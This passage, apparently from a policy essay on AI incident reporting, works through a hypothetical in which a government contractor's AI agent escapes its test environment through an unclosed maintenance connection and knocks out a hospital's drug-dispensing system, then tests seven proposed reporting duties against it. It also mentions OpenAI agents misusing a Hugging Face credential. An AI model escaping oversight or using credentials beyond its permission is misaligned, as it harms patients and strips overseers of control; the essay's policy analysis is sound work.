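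**Day 15, 15 March.** California's law may apply, because loss of control of a model has injured someone. It requires the developer to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, but the developer may not know about this one. The contractor can't describe events on a classified system to people without clearances. The NSA has probably briefed the congressional intelligence committees. State investigators are looking for a criminal gang or a foreign government.

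By day 90, 29 May, the NSA's inspector general may be reading the logs. If the Pentagon hasn't asked for the contractor's system images, the contractor can delete them from 1 June. The FBI may have linked the rented server to the contractor, but it can't share classified details with the hospital.

**Day 365, 28 February 2028.** The hospital has paid for its own repairs, and the injured patient doesn't know whom to sue. If a leak identified the contractor, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege. The public knows the hospital had an outage, but nobody has explained it.

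Now suppose that all seven duties are in force and apply to contractors and agencies as well as developers.

On 1 March the contractor copies the logs, the model and the test environment to storage outside the agent's reach, and phones the contact point. The hospital phones the same number. Staff at the contact point compare the times and internet addresses and see that the two calls concern one event. OpenAI and Hugging Face didn't make this kind of connection until a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

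By 3 March the hospital, the FBI, the developer, the health department and California's attorney general have the same short notice that an AI agent run by a US government contractor caused the outage and is no longer running. The hospital's engineers also have a list of the files the agent changed, so they can restore the drug-dispensing system sooner.

By 15 March, three investigators with security clearances are reading the logs at the contractor's office. The NSA refuses to name the foreign network that the test copied, and its director signs a statement of its reasons. The investigators don't need the name because it has no bearing on how the agent got out.

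The summary appears by 29 May. It explains that nobody had closed the maintenance connection, and that a technician dismissed an alert that monitoring software had raised five hours before the hospital lost its systems. It also identifies the contractor and gives the time the NSA learned of the escape. On 28 February 2028 the reviewers release most of the logs because the contractor has fixed the flaw. They keep the foreign network's name secret and set a date to reconsider.

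### Where the seven duties still fail

This version works partly because the contractor noticed the escape on the first day. If its monitoring had missed the agent, the hospital would have reported an unknown attacker, and the contractor might have overwritten its logs as a matter of routine. OpenAI's agents were misusing a Hugging Face credential two months before the main attack. Requiring companies to report incidents they discover does little unless they must also monitor for them.

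The duties could also fail if the test was held in a compartment. If the test's existence was secret, the contractor's manager might reasonably fear that phoning the contact point was a crime. The law would need to state that calling is lawful and give her someone with the right clearance to call. Even then, an agency willing to conceal the test could tell the investigators it had no relevant records, and they might never find out unless a whistleblower came forward.

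The president might order the NSA to refuse access altogether. A court would probably take more than a year to decide whether he had the power to do so. The summary in May would therefore have to state that investigators had not seen the logs, though it would at least name the official who had refused.

The patient could learn from a summary whom to sue and still get nothing, because the contractor could say that it needs secret evidence to defend itself, and the judge might then dismiss the case. Congress would have to create a compensation fund or make the government pay when secrecy blocks a claim. If the hospital had been in Toronto, she would also depend on whether the law counted Canadian authorities among the "competent regulators" and whether the NSA would let anyone tell them.
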